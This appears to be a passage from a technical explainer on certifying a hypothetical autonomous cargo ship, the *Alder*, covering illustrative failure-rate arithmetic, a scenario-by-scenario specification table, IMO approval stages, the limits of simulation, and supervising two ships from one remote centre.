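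Money spent on an independent check would do far more good here than money spent on faster takeovers.

The last row shows how better automation can make the ship less safe. If the *Alder* sails 6,000 hours a year and four navigators share the work, each handles about 15 calls for help a year before the upgrade and one or two after it, so their skill and vigilance may fade. The 10 per cent and 80 per cent are guesses, but a company can measure both in a simulator before and after an upgrade. It can also use drills to make up for the lost practice.

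Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one already allows for what has gone wrong before it. Suppose that one flagged failure in 100 is a blackout, which makes both the takeover and the fallback fail half the time. Per million hours there are 10,000 flagged failures, of which 100 are blackouts:

9,900 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 35

The result for flagged failures rises from 10 to 35, and the blackouts contribute 25 of that. Fog can have a similar effect, because it blinds the cameras and makes the situation harder for an officer to understand.

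These figures are rates of dangerous situations that nobody is controlling, not of accidents. At 6,000 hours a year, 60 per million hours means 0.36 such situations a year. If another ship or a shoal is close enough to hit 1 per cent of the time, the *Alder* would have an accident about once in 280 years. If one is that close half the time, as might be the case in the strait, it would have an accident once in five or six years. The same software and supervision could therefore be acceptable in one scenario and far too risky in the other.

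The calculation can help find the weakest part of a design, but it cannot prove that the ship is safe. The rate of silent failures is especially uncertain. Supporting a figure of 0.0001 per hour with 95 per cent confidence would take 30,000 hours without a silent failure, or five years of sailing for one ship. Someone would also have to look for these failures, since they leave no alarm in the log. IMO wants ships to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Within that time, the company could run each voyage's raw radar data through a separate program and count the vessels that the navigation software missed.

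### The *Alder*'s specification

The table below combines the requirements for the *Alder*. The figures are invented, and the times carry over from the earlier examples.

| Scenario | What the automation does | What people do | Time available, needed and left | Fallback | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, night | Tracks ships, chooses turns and steers, up to 3 miles either side of the track | Remote navigator watches continuously, identifies lights and answers the radio; deck officer on call, awake | 6 minutes where there are small boats; officer needs 4; 2 left | Stop and drift; if the engine will not reverse, slow down on course | In 59 unannounced calls in a row, the officer is ready within 4 minutes |
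| Busy strait | Steers and avoids ships within the traffic lane; only advises if fog blinds the cameras | Deck officer supervises on the bridge, and navigates in fog | 5 minutes; officer needs 1; 4 left | Slow down on course; then leave the lane and anchor | In simulated fog, the officer takes over before the ship leaves its lane or passes too close to a ferry |
| Port approach | Holds the channel line; keeps power on after any single electrical fault | Deck officer at the controls, with master and pilot; engineer in the control room | 60 seconds; officer needs 20; 40 left | Hold position with tugs; then anchor | With tugs attached, trip each generator in turn; steering never loses power |
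| Engine fault near shore | Starts the standby pump, slows the engine and estimates how long it can run | Deck officer chooses the course; duty engineer wakes and makes repairs; remote engineer advises | 65 minutes to drift back to the 2-mile limit; repair needs 40; 25 left | Head for open water, then drift; anchor if shallow enough | Stop both cooling pumps with one sensor stuck at "normal"; another sensor raises the alarm within a minute |
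| Lost data link, night | Keeps navigating and calls the deck officer after 15 seconds | Deck officer comes to the bridge and supervises | 6 minutes; officer is there after 4¼; 1¾ left | After 5 minutes without an officer, slow to 5 knots on course; then stop and drift | Cut both links during an encounter, once with the officer responding and once with nobody responding |

The time for the engine fault is based on the assumption that the ship starts three miles offshore, runs seaward for ten minutes at five knots and then drifts back at two knots. The engineer needs 20 minutes to get up and understand the fault, and 20 more to restart the engine.

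The *Alder* has four voyage phases here (open sea, coastal passage, strait and port approach), and in each it may have an engine fault, a lost data link, both or neither. The table lists only five of these 16 combinations. For each of the other 11, the applicant should either show that an existing row covers it or add a new one. For example, an engine fault with no data link leaves the duty engineer without advice from ashore, so the 20 minutes for the repair may be too short.

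### From simulation to a certificate

IMO divides approval into five steps: developing a preliminary design, approving it, testing, final approval and operation. The steps may overlap. Before testing begins, the Administration approves a plan that shows how the applicant will verify each high-risk function. For the *Alder*, detecting silent failures should be among the plan's highest priorities.

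Testing usually starts with simulation, which lets a tester run thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage with real ships. Remote operators should also take part in realistic validation scenarios before the ship gets its certificate, because they may not know where to look when something goes wrong, as the engineers who built the system do.

A ship can begin operating under a provisional certificate before its full-scale tests are complete. The applicant must first have tested the individual systems, and the Administration must have accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the trial to a stated period and area. IMO also expects extra protection during the trial, such as a mode of operation different from that in the final design. The *Alder* could therefore sail its trials with an officer on the bridge all night.

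Keeping an extra officer on the bridge makes the trial safer, but the trial then doesn't test whether an on-call officer can reach the bridge in four minutes and understand what is happening. It tests only the software as it will steer in service. The last part of the trial should therefore use the final crew arrangement. An extra officer could wait out of sight and step in only if the ship is about to become unsafe. The company should record every such intervention as a failed test.

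### What simulation cannot show

A simulator contains only what its builders put into it. One based on the *Dali*'s drawings would have left out the crew's use of the flushing pump, as would an STPA diagram. A simulation of the *Royal Majesty* would have revealed the danger of a loose antenna cable only if its builders had modelled an autopilot that ignored the invalid-position flag and someone had thought to disconnect the cable.

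Human behaviour is just as hard to simulate. Other ships in a simulator follow programmed assumptions about how ships behave, but the skipper of a real fishing boat may act differently. The operators being tested also expect trouble, which they wouldn't on a quiet watch.

Full-scale trials, by contrast, include the real equipment and the real sea but only a few encounters, most of them easy. They are therefore best used partly to check the simulator. The *Alder*'s testers could repeat 30 simulated encounters at sea with a cooperating vessel and compare the tracks. If the passing distances at sea regularly differ from the simulated ones by more than a tenth of a mile, the thousands of simulated results need correcting before anyone relies on them.

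### Approving a ship in stages

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, argue for widening the operating limits gradually, as evidence builds up. They observe that most autonomous vessels so far have been approved case by case within narrow limits, and they expect most ships in the near term to switch between autonomous, supervised and remote control.

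IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, requires stronger evidence as the risk increases. It was written mainly for systems that behave predictably. A later technical report, IEC TR 5469, separates AI that existing standards can fully cover, such as fixed rules, from AI that needs additional methods, such as learned image recognition. On the *Alder*, a planner that follows fixed rules could belong to the first group and the camera system to the second. An approver might therefore accept the planner's decisions before the camera's detections, and require a lookout on the bridge in the meantime.

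For the *Alder*, the stages could be:

1. The officer navigates and the software only records what it would have done.
2. The software navigates in the open sea with an officer on the bridge.
3. The officer goes on call and the remote navigator supervises.
4. The software also navigates in the strait, with an officer on the bridge.

The strongest reason to proceed in stages is that nobody can gather 300 ship-years of experience in advance. The company can learn in situations where there is time to correct mistakes, and go back a stage if the results are poor.

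Success at one stage may be weaker evidence of readiness for the next than it seems. A system that has run for ten thousand hours in the open sea without incident may still handle ferries in a strait badly. In the first stage, other ships respond to the officer's manoeuvres, so the recordings cannot show how they would have responded to the software's. An officer on the bridge may also correct small problems without reporting them. The decision to move to the next stage should therefore depend on the number of failures and interventions, including silent failures found in the recordings, rather than the number of months without an accident.

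Software updates limit which hours can be counted together. Ten sister ships could collect 30,000 hours in six months, but those hours can be combined only if all the ships ran the same version in similar waters. An update to the camera system might improve detection on average but make it worse for one kind of boat. Resetting the count to zero after every update would discourage useful fixes. A reasonable compromise is to rerun every earlier test, including those with planted faults, and keep the old hours only for functions that the update cannot affect.

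### Adding a second ship

The approval process continues after the ship enters service. IMO calls for an additional survey after major changes, such as a change to the concept of operations, a change in the list of remote centres, or a software update that may affect compatibility, security or stability. The affected part of the risk assessment may also need to be reopened, as in the Code's example of adding a second ship to a centre approved for one.

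Suppose the company also assigns the *Alder*'s remote navigator to watch a sister ship. The open-sea row of the *Alder*'s specification may no longer be valid, even though nothing on the ship has changed. If both ships call at once, the navigator needs seven minutes to be ready to act on the second, but the deadline in waters with small boats is six minutes. In those waters, the officer on call has to cover until the navigator is ready.

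The navigator will also notice less. If the share of missed silent failures rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the *Alder*'s total in the earlier calculation rises from 60 to 80 per million hours. Under RBAT, an operator who cannot watch each ship continuously does not count as an active supervisor. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest scheduling the ships so that they never need continuous attention at the same time, or designing both ships so that passive supervision is enough. The review should test the company's chosen solution with both ships in trouble at once.

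Repeating this for every pairing of ship and centre could become expensive. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards for a generic remote centre, so that each new approval can reuse earlier work. The database is still a concept, and there are no figures on how much time it would save. It should help most with hazards that stay the same from ship to ship, such as a power failure at the centre. A separate test will still be needed to show whether one navigator can follow two particular ships through the same waters.
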